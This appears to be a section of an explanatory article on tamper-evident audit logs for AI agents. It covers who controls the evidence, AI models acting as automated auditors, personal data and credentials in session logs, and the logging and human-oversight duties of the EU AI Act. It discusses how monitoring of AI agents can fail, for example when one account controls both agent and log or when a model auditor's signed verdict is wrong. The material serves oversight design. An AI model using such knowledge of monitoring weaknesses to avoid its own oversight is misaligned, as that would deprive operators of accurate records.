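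### Who controls the evidence

If the same team runs the agent, the log, the signing keys and the audit, a single compromised account can affect all of them. Brömme recommends giving the evidence system to a different part of the organisation. A small company can approximate this with separate keys or an outside audit service. Even a one-person company can send its hourly hash to a witness.

Companies will also want AI models to read the records, because no person can read them all. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a model checks the records against rules written in ordinary language, and its verdict becomes another signed statement. The signature makes the verdict harder to alter but no more likely to be right. Brömme treats an automated auditor's finding as another claim that needs evidence, including the policy version, model and prompt behind it. He also recommends that people regularly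 compare a sample of findings with the original records. Brömme considers it an open question whether evidence about the auditor solves the problem or only adds more evidence that must itself be checked.

### Personal data and secrets in the log

A complete log is also an attractive target for thieves. The session logs that Kainan and Hershman describe contain prompts, the model's reasoning, and the arguments and results of tool calls. For a support agent, these include customers' names, addresses and complaints. The logs may also contain passwords that someone pasted into a conversation.

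The pipeline's entries can be much smaller because they only have to include the fields an auditor needs, which the rules determine. The refund entry needs the amount, but it can identify the card by its last four digits and an internal reference. Credentials should never reach the log. The pipeline has to remove them before it writes an entry, because removing a password from a chained entry breaks the chain.

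Cutting too much brings back the undecidable policy. If the shop blacks out refund amounts to protect customers, nobody can check the 200-euro rule.

Customers may also have a right to have their data deleted, which conflicts with storage that permits no deletion. The shop can keep personal details in an ordinary database and put only their hash in the chained entry, so the chain remains valid when the details are deleted. The hashed data has to include a long random value that the shop deletes along with the details. Without it, somebody could hash every possible phone number and see which one matches.

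Kainan and Hershman consider it an advantage that their signed statement keeps its information after someone deletes a log for privacy reasons. The statement does keep the facts written in it, such as the owner and the model, but it keeps only a digest of the deleted log, and nobody can check a policy against a digest. The gate would also block any later release that cites the missing log, unless the operator adds an exception for lawful deletions.

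### Logging and oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act will require logs for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system once it is in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* give the rules on keeping those logs. Together with Article 14, which Kainan and Hershman discuss, the main duties are:

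| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider (the system's developer) | A system that can log events automatically |
| 14 | Provider | A design that lets people oversee the system effectively during use |
| 19 | Provider | Keeping the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer (the organisation using the system) | Competent people with the authority to oversee it, and logs kept for at least six months |

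Both retention periods give way to other law, in particular data-protection law.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union postponed them in 2026 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. A system already on the market before the relevant date generally falls under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If it is intended for public authorities, its providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

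Under the EU AI Act, an agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list, while a shop's refund agent probably wouldn't be. Article 12 states what a high-risk system's logs are for, but it prescribes fields only for remote biometric identification. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 also doesn't mention hash chains, signatures or witnesses, so a company could comply even if its own administrators can edit the log.

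A log cannot replace human oversight. A recruiter that kept a flawless record of every applicant the agent rejected would meet its duty to keep logs, but it would still fail its duty to provide human oversight if nobody had the power to stop or reverse a rejection.
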